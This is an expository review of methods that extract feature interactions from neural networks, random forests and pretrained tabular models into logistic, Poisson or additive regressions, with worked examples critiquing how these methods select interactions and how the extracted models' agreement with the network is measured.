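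Two fields can both have high scores without interacting. Suppose a network computes ab + cd, and DNN2LR flags all four features in the same case. The count goes up for six pairs, four triples and one group of four, but only two of these eleven combinations are interactions in the network. A high score means that something else changes a feature's contribution, and DNN2LR uses the count to guess indirectly what it is. This works if a and b often have high scores in cases where c and d do not.

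The count also favours pairs. Every case that counts towards a triple also counts towards each pair in it, so a triple can never have a higher count than any of its pairs. Liu and colleagues found more pairs than larger combinations in their final models and suggested that pairs may usually be more important, but their way of counting would favour pairs even if they were not.

The 5 percent threshold selects a fixed share rather than setting a minimum score, so DNN2LR produces a full shortlist even from a network with no interactions. The next step has to remove the useless candidates.

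### Fitting the regression and choosing the crosses

Each candidate becomes a set of cross features, one for every combination of values. Crossing occupation with region, for example, gives one input for teachers in the north and another for teachers in the south. Liu and colleagues fit a single logistic regression to the training labels, using the original features and the cross features of all the candidates.

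They then choose among the candidates with a greedy search on the validation cases. The search starts with the part of the logit that comes from the original features and calculates its AUC. It then tries adding each candidate's part of the logit, keeps the candidate that raises the AUC most, and repeats this until no remaining candidate raises it. The search is fast because it reuses the weights from the single regression instead of refitting them.

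A candidate enters if it raises the AUC by any amount. Hundreds of candidates are tested on the same validation cases, so some can enter by chance. Others can enter because the search starts with weights for the original features that were fitted alongside all the crosses. For example, the cross features for teachers in each region together cover all teachers, so they can absorb part of the main effect of being a teacher. Adding the cross of occupation and region back may then raise the AUC by restoring that effect, even if occupation and region do not interact.

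### A test on four logical rules

Liu and colleagues checked the inconsistency score on four tiny data sets, each with two yes/no fields. The label followed a different rule in each: AND (both yes), OR (at least one yes), XOR (exactly one yes) and XNOR (both yes or both no). A logistic regression needs a cross feature to separate the positive and negative cases for XOR and XNOR, but not for AND and OR.

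They trained a network on each data set until its AUC reached 1.0. The inconsistency values were extremely small for AND and OR and relatively large for XOR and XNOR, which is what they wanted.

The test treats AND and OR as rules without interactions, which is true only in a limited sense. The label for AND is the product ab, so its four-point difference is 1. The difference is −1 for OR, −2 for XOR and 2 for XNOR. A network can rank the AND cases perfectly with the additive logit −3 + 2a + 2b or with a logit that contains an interaction, so the correct score depends on which function the network learned. Liu and colleagues tested whether a logistic regression needs a cross to separate the cases, which is a sensible question if the aim is prediction.

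The test also used only two fields, which form a single pair, so it could not show whether counting flagged fields finds the right pairs among many.

### Probability or logit

The sigmoid function, as well as interactions, can affect the inconsistency score. The slope of a probability equals the slope of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). In the loan model without an interaction, this factor is 0.197 for a borrower who has only missed a payment and 0.250 for one who has also lost income. The missed payment's contribution to the probability therefore varies, although its contribution to the logit is always 2.

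The table gives the scores for the two loan models. All four groups have the same number of borrowers, and each feature's embedding is the single number 1 when the feature is on.

| Feature | Interaction in the model | Inconsistency from the logit | Inconsistency from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | None | 0 | 0.0029 |
| Missed payment | 1.5ab | 0.56 | 0.0041 |
| Fallen income | None | 0 | 0.0053 |
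| Fallen income | 1.5ab | 0.56 | 0.0179 |

The score separates the two models perfectly on the logit scale, but on the probability scale a drop in income scores higher in the model without an interaction than a missed payment does in the model with one.

Liu and colleagues differentiate "the prediction made by the DNN model", which, taken literally, is the probability, because their network's output layer is a sigmoid. They justify the method by describing the network as a collection of linear pieces and arguing that contributions stay constant when the output is a sum of separate functions of the fields. With a sigmoid at the end, both statements apply to the logit but not to the probability. An analyst who wants to use DNN2LR to find interactions for a logistic regression should therefore differentiate the logit.

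Using the probability would also distort the count of flagged fields. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every field in a case, so an unusually high or low value shifts many contributions at once. DNN2LR could then flag several fields because the network was unusually certain or uncertain about that case.

### Results on six data sets

The main comparison used four public data sets and two from Liu and colleagues' own work in finance. Of the public data sets, Employee covers requests for access to computer systems at Amazon, Criteo covers clicks on advertisements, and Allstate and BNP cover insurance claims. The figures are AUCs multiplied by 100.

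| Data set | Fields | Plain logistic regression | Network | AutoCross | DNN2LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 9 | 86.75 | 87.85 | 89.42 | 89.58 |
| Criteo | 39 | 78.51 | 79.95 | 80.36 | 80.48 |
| Allstate | 130 | 86.10 | 86.60 | 86.41 | 86.72 |
| BNP | 132 | 73.32 | 74.08 | 74.73 | 75.48 |
| Finance 1 | 193 | 72.36 | 74.60 | 74.81 | 75.26 |
| Finance 2 | 358 | 78.16 | 79.68 | 79.39 | 79.91 |
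| Mean | | 79.20 | 80.46 | 80.85 | 81.24 |

DNN2LR had the highest AUC on every data set, ahead of the three other methods in the table and eight more. It led the network by an average of 0.78 points and plain logistic regression by about 2 points. Liu and colleagues ran it ten times with different starting weights and found that its lead over the second-best method was statistically significant on all six data sets. The repeated runs rule out a lucky choice of starting weights, but they don't show how much the results would vary with a new sample of cases.

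DNN2LR's lead over the network may partly reflect uneven tuning. Liu and colleagues tried several settings for DNN2LR's flagging threshold and shortlist length, and they tuned the learning rate and penalty of the plain logistic regression. But they fixed the network's learning rate, penalty and embedding size in advance. A better-tuned network could have closed some of the gap, although it might also have given DNN2LR a better shortlist.

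### AutoCross, the main competitor

AutoCross finds crosses without a network. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe it as a tool that the company 4Paradigm supplies to customers such as banks and hospitals. AutoCross starts with the original fields, tries every pairwise cross and adds the best one to the set. It then tries all pairs from the enlarged set, so it can build larger crosses from smaller ones, such as ABCD from AB and CD.

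Fitting a full logistic regression for every candidate would take too long, so AutoCross fits only the weights of the new cross and keeps the others fixed. It also divides the training data into blocks and starts every candidate with one block. The better half receive two more blocks, the better half of those receive four more, and so on until one candidate is left.

This elimination works poorly when there are many fields and too few cases. The second finance data set has 358 fields, which make 63,903 pairs. On their wide data sets, Liu and colleagues used the minimum number of blocks the procedure allows, which is 65,535 for this many pairs. Setting aside a fifth of the training data for validation left about 121,000 cases, or roughly two per block. AutoCross would therefore have had to eliminate half of the pairs after fitting each one to about two cases. Liu and colleagues attribute its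 weaker results on wide data sets to the small amount of data for each candidate. None of the ten data sets in Luo and colleagues' own tests had more than 76 fields.

DNN2LR is faster because it trains only one network and one logistic regression. Liu and colleagues report that on wide data sets it ran 6 to 50 times as fast as AutoCross and AutoFM, another method that learns which crosses to use. The advantage grew with the number of fields.

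In Luo and colleagues' tests, logistic regression with AutoCross features had a higher AUC than a deep network on nine of ten data sets, including Employee (0.894 against 0.875). A logistic regression with well-chosen crosses can therefore beat a network even when the crosses don't come from one, so DNN2LR's higher AUC is not evidence that the network had learned the crosses DNN2LR selected. Running the same fitting and selection steps on a random shortlist of the same length would be a useful control, but Liu and colleagues' 2020 comparison does not include this.

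### Credit scoring and the order of fitting

In February 2021, Liu and colleagues published a version of DNN2LR for credit scoring, where lenders want accurate models they can inspect. They present automatic feature crossing as a way to make logistic regression more accurate with little manual feature engineering.

A lender that inspects the coefficients also needs to know the order in which the analyst fitted them. The analyst can fit the weights of the original features first and keep them fixed while fitting the crosses, as AutoCross does when it compares candidates. This stops the crosses from absorbing the main effects and so removes the problem with the starting point of the greedy search, but it also changes what the coefficients mean.

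Suppose the loan model with the 1.5ab term describes borrowers perfectly and the four groups are equal in size. A logistic regression without the interaction, fitted to these borrowers, gives approximately −3.94 + 3.08a + 2.18b. If the analyst fixes these weights and adds a cross with one coefficient for each group, an exact fit requires these coefficients:

| Group | Coefficient of the cross feature |
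|---|---|
| Neither | 0.94 |
| Missed payment only | −0.14 |
| Fallen income only | −0.25 |
| Both | 0.18 |

The predictions are all correct, and the four-point difference of the coefficients is still 1.5, up to rounding. But the coefficient for borrowers with both features is only 0.18, and the largest coefficient belongs to the group with neither feature. Someone who read 0.18 as the size of the interaction would underestimate it by a factor of about eight.

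### Agreement with the network

DNN2LR's logistic regression had a higher AUC than the network on all six data sets, so it cannot have been an exact copy of the network on any of them. The difference was 1.73 points on Employee and 0.12 on Allstate. Even the small difference on Allstate doesn't show that the models agreed closely, because two models can rank different cases wrongly and still have the same AUC. Measuring agreement would have required comparing the two models' outputs case by case, which Liu and colleagues did not do in the 2020 study.

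They also did not report how many crosses were selected in all ten runs. The AUC can be stable even if the crosses change from run to run. For example, if income and occupation are closely related, one run might cross income with region and another might cross occupation with region, with almost equal AUCs. A bank that only wants good predictions could accept either model, but if it presents the crosses as discoveries about its network or its customers, it needs to know whether a second run would find them again.

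### Reading the finished model

Liu and colleagues describe the final logistic regression as globally interpretable, but they did not test whether people could understand it. The number of coefficients alone makes it doubtful that they could. Following AutoCross, DNN2LR creates versions of each numerical feature with 10, 100 and 1,000 intervals. Crossing two features with 100 intervals each gives 10,000 possible cross features. A four-way cross, the largest DNN2LR considers, gives 10,000 with 10 intervals per feature and 100 million with 100.

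Categorical fields can be just as large. Luo and colleagues counted 7,518 values in the nine fields of Employee, an average of about 835 per field. Two fields of that size have almost 700,000 possible combinations, while the training set has about 29,000 cases. Most combinations never occur in the training set, and the coefficients of many others may depend on one or two cases.

A single prediction is easier to follow, because only one cross feature from each selected cross is active. A lender can list the numbers that add up to one applicant's logit and check the sum. With hundreds of fields and crosses, the list would be long, but it would show exactly how the model reached that score.

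Even very short logistic regressions can be hard to use in this way. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan and analysed the answers of 36 participants. The participants saw the coefficients of a two-feature logistic regression, an input and the resulting probability, and had to predict how the probability would change when one feature changed. They usually got the direction right, but when asked to choose the approximate size of the change from four options, they most often answered "don't know", and few answers were correct.

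Participants did much better with a second version of each model, which replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Their share of correct answers about size was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval). Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, so those who knew the formula for logistic regression had no clear reason to apply it. A lender's analysts would know the formula, but they would also have to deal with far more than two features.

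## What happens when other models choose the terms and the data set the coefficients?

DNN2LR shortlists terms with a network, then fits their coefficients to the original labels. Other researchers also fit the coefficients to the original labels but use a different model to shortlist the terms. Havrylenko and Heger train a network on top of an insurer's existing formula, Levy and O’Malley use a random forest, and Jia and colleagues use a network pretrained on synthetic tables.

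### Adding one missing pair to an insurance formula

Motor insurers usually predict the number of claims per year with a Poisson regression. It works like a logistic regression, but its terms add up to the logarithm of the expected number of claims instead of a logit. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore multiplies the expected claims by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Havrylenko and Heger start from an existing Poisson regression, the benchmark, and look for the pair of features whose interaction would improve it most.

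Their network has the benchmark built into it:

log(expected claims) = log(benchmark's expected claims) + network(x)

The benchmark's part stays fixed and the last weights of the network part start at zero, so before training the combined model makes exactly the same predictions as the benchmark. Anything the network part then learns is something the benchmark lacked. For this step, the analyst needs only the benchmark's predictions, not its formula.

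The second step uses Neural Interaction Detection to score every pair of features in the network part. A categorical feature takes up several inputs, so a pair that includes one gets several scores, which the analyst has to combine. Havrylenko and Heger recommend the minimum for finding pairs in which most categories interact, the maximum for pairs in which a single category interacts strongly, and the mean for pairs that interact strongly on average.

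In the third step, the analyst fits a small Poisson regression for each of the top-ranked pairs. Each regression multiplies the benchmark's prediction by e^(interaction term) and estimates only that term's coefficients from the observed claims. The analyst usually picks the pair with the lowest AIC (Akaike information criterion), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty of 2 for each coefficient. The analyst then adds that pair's interaction term to the benchmark and refits the whole formula, because coefficients fitted on top of frozen main effects can be misleading, as the credit example showed.

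Postcodes and vehicle models can have too many categories for even a small regression. For these features, Havrylenko and Heger first group the categories whose embeddings in the network are similar. The network therefore determines both which pair of features goes into an interaction term and how that term groups the postcodes.

### A test with two million artificial records

To check the method, Havrylenko and Heger generated two million records with ten features from a known formula. The first eight features were standard normal and independent, except for a correlation of 0.5 between x₂ and x₈, and the last two were categorical. The logarithm of the expected claims contained separate effects of x₁, x₂, x₃ and the two categorical features, plus two interactions, 0.5x₄x₅ and 0.125x₅²x₆, which the benchmark left out.

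| Pair | Score in the first round | In the true formula? |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ and x₅ | 70.0 | Yes |
| x₅ and x₆ | 37.3 | Yes |
| x₄ and x₆ | 34.8 | No |
| x₅ and x₁₀ | 24.3 | No |
| x₄ and x₁₀ | 24.0 | No |

The two true pairs scored highest, but the second, at 37.3, was only just ahead of a false pair at 34.8. Havrylenko and Heger attribute the false pair's score to the overlap between the two true interactions. Since x₅ interacts with both x₄ and x₆, hidden units that help with both interactions can have large weights from x₄ and x₆ too, so these two variables get a high score as a pair when the score is based on shared units. No cutoff chosen in advance would reliably have separated the true pair from the false one, so the method depends on the small regressions to reject false pairs.

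The first round correctly selected x₄ and x₅, the pair with the lowest AIC of the five candidates. Adding their product to the benchmark cut the AIC from 804,445 to 769,424.

Havrylenko and Heger also tried a common alternative, boosted trees with Friedman's H-statistic. On 10,000 of the records, it ranked the two true pairs first by a wide margin. With the same trees but 100,000 records, it gave the maximum score of 1 to some false pairs, including x₇ and x₈, neither of which appears in the formula. Gao and Sun later described this weakness for pairs with almost no effect.

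The network saved little time on a problem of this size. Training it took about 170 seconds, scoring the pairs about 1 second, and fitting each small regression about 7 seconds. Ten features have only 45 pairs, so an analyst could have skipped the network and fitted a small regression for every pair in about five minutes. With 50 features and the same time per regression, all 1,225 pairs would take more than two hours, so the network would be worth training.

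### The right pair in the wrong form

For the second round, Havrylenko and Heger trained a new network on top of the improved benchmark. The pair x₅ and x₆ now ranked first, with a score of 25.2 against 18.9 for the next pair. But when they entered it as the plain product x₅x₆, its coefficient had a p-value of 0.059, even though they had 1.8 million records to fit it on. An analyst using the usual 5 percent threshold would have dropped a real interaction that the network had learned.

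The true term is 0.125x₅²x₆, so the slope with respect to x₆ is 0.125x₅². That is 0.5 when x₅ is 2, and also 0.5 when x₅ is −2. A product bx₅x₆ has a slope of 2b in the first case and −2b in the second. Any value of b that improves the fit for positive x₅ makes it equally worse for negative x₅, and the best compromise is zero. In terms of covariance,

cov(x₅x₆, x₅²x₆) = E(x₅³) × E(x₆²) = 0,

because positive and negative cubes cancel when x₅ is distributed symmetrically around zero. More data would not have helped, since the coefficient being estimated was itself zero.

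If x₅ were never negative, and instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the plain product would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true term and would have done almost as well as the right form. Whether a product can detect this kind of interaction therefore depends partly on where the analyst sets zero on the feature's scale.

Havrylenko and Heger then let each feature in the pair enter either unchanged or squared. The form x₅²x₆ performed best, lowering the AIC of the small regression from 769,406 to 763,910. Both regressions had the same number of coefficients, so the whole drop comes from the better fit.

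Part of that improvement comes from a main effect, though. The term x₅²x₆ is the sum of x₆ and (x₅² − 1)x₆. Because x₅² averages 1, the first part is the term's main effect, and it accounts for a third of the term's variance. The benchmark contained no x₆ term, and adding one would have captured that part without any interaction.

The next table compares the models on records that Havrylenko and Heger kept for testing. Deviance measures how badly the predictions fit, so lower is better.

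| Model | Deviance on test records |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.3314 |
| With x₄x₅ | 0.3134 |
| With x₄x₅ and the plain product x₅x₆ | 0.3134 |
| With x₄x₅ and x₅²x₆ | 0.3104 |
| Network on top of the original benchmark | 0.3049 |

The two correct terms recovered about four fifths of the network's advantage over the benchmark. Apart from a cap on a few very high claim rates, the final formula's only remaining error was in the effect of x₃ by itself. The true effect is a wave, 0.5|x₃|sin(2x₃), and the benchmark approximated it with a parabola, so the rest of the network's advantage probably has little to do with interactions. The poor fit for x₃ may also have affected the second ranking, where three of the four false pairs in the top five included x₃. If the network part was using x₃ heavily to correct the benchmark, x₃ would have had large weights into many shared units.

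A ranked list of feature pairs doesn't specify the form of each interaction, so the analyst has to choose it separately. Havrylenko and Heger suggest trying several powers of each feature or dividing the features into intervals. To choose the intervals, they suggest first fitting a smooth surface for the pair, then using a decision tree to find where the surface changes most. They also applied the method to French motor insurance data, where the true form is unknown.

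### Borrowing interactions from a random forest

Levy and O'Malley's software package, InteractionTransformer, takes its shortlist from a random forest. Each decision tree in the forest is trained on a random resample of the cases, with a random selection of features available at each split. For example, a tree can create an interaction by splitting on income only for borrowers who have missed a payment.

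The package finds these interactions by calculating SHAP interaction values, which use Shapley's rules to divide each prediction among single features and pairs of features. It sums the values for each pair over all cases, puts the products of the highest-scoring pairs into a logistic regression, and fits the regression to the labels.

Levy and O'Malley first compared forests with plain logistic regression on 556 public data sets, where the forests had an average AUC of 0.87 and the logistic regressions 0.81. They then kept the 277 data sets with 5 to 110 features and 50 to 2,500 cases, the range where they considered a standard regression most sensible. On these, the forests averaged 0.86 and the regressions 0.78, a gap of 0.08 that interactions might help to close.

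For each data set, they compared the gain from adding interactions to the logistic regression with the forest's lead over the plain version. The best-fitting straight line was

gain in AUC = 0.26 × forest's lead − 0.01.

The line predicts that the added products closed less than a quarter of the gap, the share the slope alone may suggest, because the negative intercept is large compared with the gains. If the forest leads by 0.10, the predicted gain is 0.016. At the average lead of 0.077, the predicted gain is 0.01, which is also roughly the average gain over all 277 data sets, because a least-squares line passes through the averages. Both published coefficients are rounded, so the true average could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.015. For leads below about 0.04, the line predicts a small loss from adding the products.

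The hybrid model beat the forest on 61 of the 277 data sets. Some of these wins may not be due to the added products, because a plain logistic regression can beat a forest when the true logit is a weighted sum of the features. In one of Levy and O'Malley's simulations, which had a single feature and therefore no possible interactions, logistic regression classified 90.7 percent of cases correctly and the forest 74.6 percent.

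They also report 37 data sets on which the forest beat plain logistic regression but the hybrid performed about as well as the forest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the 37 whose hybrid results were furthest above the fitted line. The hybrid can sometimes match the forest, but an analyst cannot know in advance whether it will do so on a new data set.

Much of the remaining gap could come from nonlinear effects of single features. Another simulation had only one feature, and the outcome was mostly positive when it lay between −6 and −2.5 or between 0 and 1.5. Logistic regression got 74.8 percent of cases right and the forest got 94.8 percent, a difference that interactions could not have reduced with only one feature. Levy and O'Malley suggest combining their package with a tool that finds transformations of single features, which they expect could recover most of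 the difference.

The forest may also be unnecessary for many small tables. Levy and O'Malley gave a lasso all the pairwise products to select from, and it performed about as well as the hybrid over the 277 data sets. With 20 features there are only 190 products, which a lasso can handle without a shortlist.

### Two medical examples

A shortlist helped much more in Levy and O'Malley's example of epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on another. On test data, plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while the forest reached 0.80. The genes evidently had little predictive value in a formula without interactions. Adding the forest's interactions raised the logistic regression's AUC to 0.85, and four of those interactions had much higher SHAP scores than the rest.

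The hybrid probably beat the forest because the product fit the way the genes interacted well. A regression needs one coefficient for a product, while a forest has to approximate it with many splits, each based on part of the data. The lasso did worse here, with an AUC of 0.77, and the largest odds ratios in its model all belonged to interactions that were highly correlated with one another. Levy and O'Malley complain that this hid the genes' main effects.

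Their other example predicts diabetes among Pima people, a Native American group. Logistic regression and the forest both had an AUC of 0.83, and adding interactions to the regression did not change its AUC. The added interactions were not statistically significant, which Levy and O'Malley take as a sign that the simpler model was already right.

The explanation changed even though the AUC did not. The top interaction, between body mass index and a blood plasma measurement, became the most important variable in the hybrid model by SHAP value. Both features are always positive, so unless an analyst centres them first, their product rises when either does. The model can then attribute much of their separate effects to the product, without the product adding information. A doctor who saw only the importance chart might conclude that the combination of high body mass index and high plasma readings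 mattered most, even though a model without the interaction predicted equally well.

### Borrowing interactions from a pretrained network

TabDistill, the method of Jia and colleagues, usually takes its interactions from TabPFN. Unlike an ordinary network, TabPFN is not trained on the table being analysed. An analyst gives it labelled cases along with the new cases, and it predicts the new labels without changing its weights. Those weights are the same whether the table covers car prices or heart disease, so a detector that reads only weights cannot find the interactions in a particular table.

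TabDistill therefore works from the outputs. For each case in the table, SPEX switches features on and off to estimate which interactions affect the prediction, with at most three features per interaction in the main tests. TabDistill then counts how many cases each interaction appears in and keeps the most frequent ones. Like the count in DNN2LR, this favours common interactions over strong but rare ones. Finally, the analyst fits a generalized additive model that includes the chosen interactions to the original labels.

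Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, all with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. They compared seven versions of TabDistill, each with a different interaction index, with RuleFit and with FAST, a quick procedure for choosing pairs that comes with the software they used for the final models. They ranked these nine methods on each data set. The table gives the average ranks of the main version of TabDistill and its two rivals, where 1 is best. They used the average absolute error for regression and the AUC for classification, among other measures.

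| Interactions allowed | TabDistill, regression | FAST, regression | RuleFit, regression | TabDistill, classification | FAST, classification | RuleFit, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 4.91 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.68 | 5.94 | 3.36 | 3.91 | 4.59 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 | 3.64 | 3.82 | 4.68 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 5.15 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 | 3.59 | 3.77 | 4.00 |

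TabDistill's advantage was clearest when the model could have only one interaction, when choosing the right one matters most. The advantage shrank as the number of interactions grew, and for classification FAST was slightly ahead with five or six. On two other classification measures, accuracy and the F1 score, TabDistill beat both other methods at every number of interactions. It also did well when Jia and colleagues replaced TabPFN with TabICL, another pretrained network for tables.

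Average ranks do not show how large the differences were. Seven of the nine methods are closely related, so another method that does very slightly worse than all seven drops seven places. None of the nine is a model without interactions, so the ranks also cannot show how much the interactions improved prediction.

On a data set of prices for 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, for example, the models with ten interactions each had average errors of $536 for TabDistill, $540 for FAST and $546 for RuleFit. These differences are small, and the comparison may not be entirely fair to RuleFit. Five of its ten interactions were the same combination of vehicle model, age and mileage, so it had only six different ones.

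Jia and colleagues highlight a three-way interaction that TabDistill found in the car data, between longitude, latitude and whether the car is a sport model. They support it with a table of median prices in four regions. For non-sport models, the four-point difference between the regions is 9.80 − 9.39 − 9.30 + 9.40 = 0.51 thousand dollars, or about $510. For sport models it is −$100. The difference of about $610 is consistent with a three-way interaction. But the table does not hold age or mileage constant, and sport models are several thousand dollars cheaper in every region, which suggests that the two groups differ in other ways. Some of the $610 could reflect where the older cars were for sale.

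The small tables also made the search easy. Nine features can be switched on and off in only 512 ways, and Jia and colleagues allowed SPEX 500 network outputs for each case, so an exhaustive search would have needed about as many. We can therefore learn little from these tests about how TabDistill would do on a table with 200 columns, where an analyst would most need the help. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation on large data sets.

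### Would the method choose the same terms again?

Jia and colleagues tested how stable the choice of terms is by running each method with smaller samples and counting how many of its eight interactions matched those it chose with a sample of 500.

| Sample size | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
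| 400 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

TabDistill looks much more stable than FAST and RuleFit, but "sample size" means something different for it. For TabDistill, it is the number of network outputs that SPEX may use. FAST and RuleFit do not query a network in this way, so for them it can only be the number of cases from the table. TabDistill's figures therefore show how much the interactions it selects depend on the search effort, whereas FAST and RuleFit were fitted to different data each time. To find out whether TabDistill would select the same interactions in a new sample of cars or patients, Jia and colleagues would have had to give TabPFN different cases too.

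Even so, the choice of interactions was not completely stable. Using 400 outputs instead of 500 changed an average of two of the eight interactions, although the data and the network were the same. The predictions hardly got worse. Their average rank typically moved by no more than about 0.5 as the number of outputs varied from 100 to 500, so several different lists of interactions were evidently about equally useful.

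### Surfaces instead of products

TabDistill's final model is a generalized additive model called an explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves and surfaces from many small decision trees. The data determine the shape of each surface as well as its size. This largely removes the problem Havrylenko and Heger ran into, because a surface for x₅ and x₆ can take the shape of x₅²x₆ without the analyst thinking of that formula.

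The drawback is that each interaction no longer has a single coefficient. An analyst can draw a pairwise surface as a coloured grid and read the effect of any combination from it, but an interaction of three features needs a separate grid for each value of the third. In the car example, TabDistill's list included an interaction of four features (vehicle model, age, latitude and longitude) and several of its subsets, such as vehicle model and age. The fitted model can shift part of an effect from the larger function to the smaller one without changing any prediction, so an analyst cannot read the surface for vehicle model and age in isolation.

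Results from models that fit a flexible surface to each pair may not carry over to logistic regression. If TabDistill picks a pair because such a surface improves the predictions, entering the pair as a plain product could lose most of the benefit, as happened with x₅x₆. Jia and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the fitting method matters. They gave the same kind of shortlist, with four interactions, to two types of generalized additive model on a set of regression tasks. The explainable boosting machine had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, behind only TabPFN itself at 1.63. The other type, which uses smooth curves, averaged 4.65, worse than an ordinary linear regression at 4.33.

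Another option is to build the surfaces into the network. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) proposes an insurance network with one unit for each feature and one for each pair of features. The logarithm of expected claims is a weighted sum of these units, so an actuary can plot every interaction directly. Nothing needs to be extracted or refitted, but the insurer has to use this network instead of the one it already has, and the network cannot represent interactions among three or more features.

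### Whose interactions are they?

These studies give reasonable evidence that a flexible model can help an analyst improve a simpler one. The gains are large when the data contain strong interactions that the simpler model lacks, as in the gene data, and small in many ordinary tabular data sets. They also depend on entering each interaction in a suitable form.

If adding interactions improves predictions, that is evidence about the data, whichever model supplied the shortlist, as the AutoCross results already suggested. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, used a method called GLIDER to find interactions in one network that predicts ad clicks, and added them as cross features to four other networks. On the Criteo data, this raised the AUC of all four by 0.001 to 0.002.

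Refitting can remove the interactions that an auditor would most want to know about. Suppose a bank's network has learned from a few unusual cases that a missed payment is a much worse sign for renters than for other borrowers, but the pattern doesn't hold in general. A detector may well shortlist the interaction between renting and missed payments. The analyst then fits its coefficient to the full set of labels, gets a value close to zero and drops the term. Dropping it improves the formula, but the network still penalizes renters more for missed payments, and the formula doesn't show this.

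A reader can also make the opposite mistake and overlook an interaction that the network learned. In the artificial insurance test, the network had learned the interaction between x₅ and x₆, but their plain product was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. A reader of that regression might have concluded that the network treated the two features separately. Levy and O'Malley's study had no deep network to explain, and its coefficients describe patients' outcomes, not the forest's predictions.

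*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studies how TabPFN reaches its predictions by examining the network's internal activations on synthetic tables whose true formulas are known. It reports that the correct answer can already be found in the activations before the final layer, and that researchers still understand very little about how such networks compute their predictions. TabDistill does not examine these computations, since it needs only the network's outputs to choose the terms and only the labels to fit their coefficients.

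## How closely does an extracted model agree with the network?

An extracted model can stand in for a network only if the two give similar outputs for the same cases. Analysts measure this similarity in several ways, and a model can score perfectly on one and very poorly on another.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an analyst runs n cases through both models. For each case, z and p are the network's logit and probability, and ẑ and p̂ are those of the extracted model. Common measures of fidelity are:

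R² on the logit = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

mean error on the probability = (1/n) Σ|p − p̂|

label agreement = share of cases for which both models predict the same label

Here z̄ is the network's average logit. R² is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a model that predicts z̄ for every case, and negative for a model that does worse than that. The predicted label is usually "yes" when the probability is above 0.5.

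The next table compares two copies of the loan network that includes the 1.5ab term, for four equally large groups of borrowers. The additive copy, −3.375 + 2.75a + 1.75b, is the best fit to the network's logits without an interaction term. The shrunken copy divides every network logit by ten.

| Borrower | Network: logit (probability) | Additive copy | Shrunken copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −3 (0.047) | −3.375 (0.033) | −0.3 (0.426) |
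| Missed payment only | −1 (0.269) | −0.625 (0.349) | −0.1 (0.475) |
| Fallen income only | −2 (0.119) | −1.625 (0.165) | −0.2 (0.450) |
| Both | 1.5 (0.818) | 1.125 (0.755) | 0.15 (0.537) |
| **R² on the logit** | | 0.95 | −0.18 |
| **Mean error on the probability** | | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Label agreement** | | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken copy agrees with the network on every label and ranks the borrowers in the same order, so it has the same AUC. But it predicts a 43 percent chance of default for borrowers with neither feature, while the network predicts 5 percent.

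The additive copy has an R² of 0.95 although it has no interaction term. The least-squares fit moved most of the interaction into the main effects, raising the coefficient of a from 2 to 2.75 and that of b from 1 to 1.75, which left an error of only 0.375 in each group. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a copy contains the network's interactions.

Large disagreements about rare events can look small on the probability scale. If the network gives a case a probability of 0.001 and the copy gives it 0.0001, the difference is only 0.0009, but the logits differ by 2.3 and the odds by a factor of ten. This hardly matters to a lender who rejects everyone above a 10 percent cutoff, but it matters a great deal to an insurer who sets prices from the probabilities. Label agreement can also hide disagreements about rare events. If the network predicts "no" for 97 percent of cases, a formula that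 always predicts "no" agrees with it 97 percent of the time.

### Agreement on which inputs?

A fidelity figure holds only for the cases on which the analyst measured it. Among borrowers without a missed payment, the additive copy's errors are still 0.375, but its R² drops from 0.95 to 0.44. R² measures errors relative to the spread of the network's logits, and for these borrowers the logits are all either −3 or −2. An analyst who sees a low R² in a subgroup should also check the typical size of the error, since the copy may be no worse there than elsewhere.

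Measured fidelity can also be too high if the test cases leave out some combinations of features, which happens easily when inputs are correlated, or if the analyst also used those cases to fit the copy. New cases from the population where the model will be used give the most relevant figure.

### Fitting an additive model to the network's logits

Imitated coefficients come from a least-squares fit to the network's logits. In 2018, Tan and colleagues tested this kind of imitation with learned curves instead of straight lines, copying networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. They built the curves from small decision trees in one version and smooth splines in the other, and the two gave very similar results. The table shows the tree version, with one curve per feature and no interactions. The fidelity error is the root mean squared difference between the copy's outputs and the network's.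 These outputs are logits for the last three data sets.

| Data set | Fidelity error | Copy's performance | Network's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | Error 0.98 | Error 0.38 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | Error 2.35 | Error 1.91 |
| Telescope signals (Magic) | 1.78 | AUC 0.908 | AUC 0.941 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | AUC 0.822 | AUC 0.822 |
| Credit (FICO) | 0.15 | AUC 0.794 | AUC 0.794 |

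An error of 0.15 on the logit changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2, so the credit copy was close to its network. The telescope copy's error of 1.78 changes them by a factor of about 6. Its AUC was still 0.908, which again shows that a copy can rank cases well without closely matching its network's outputs.

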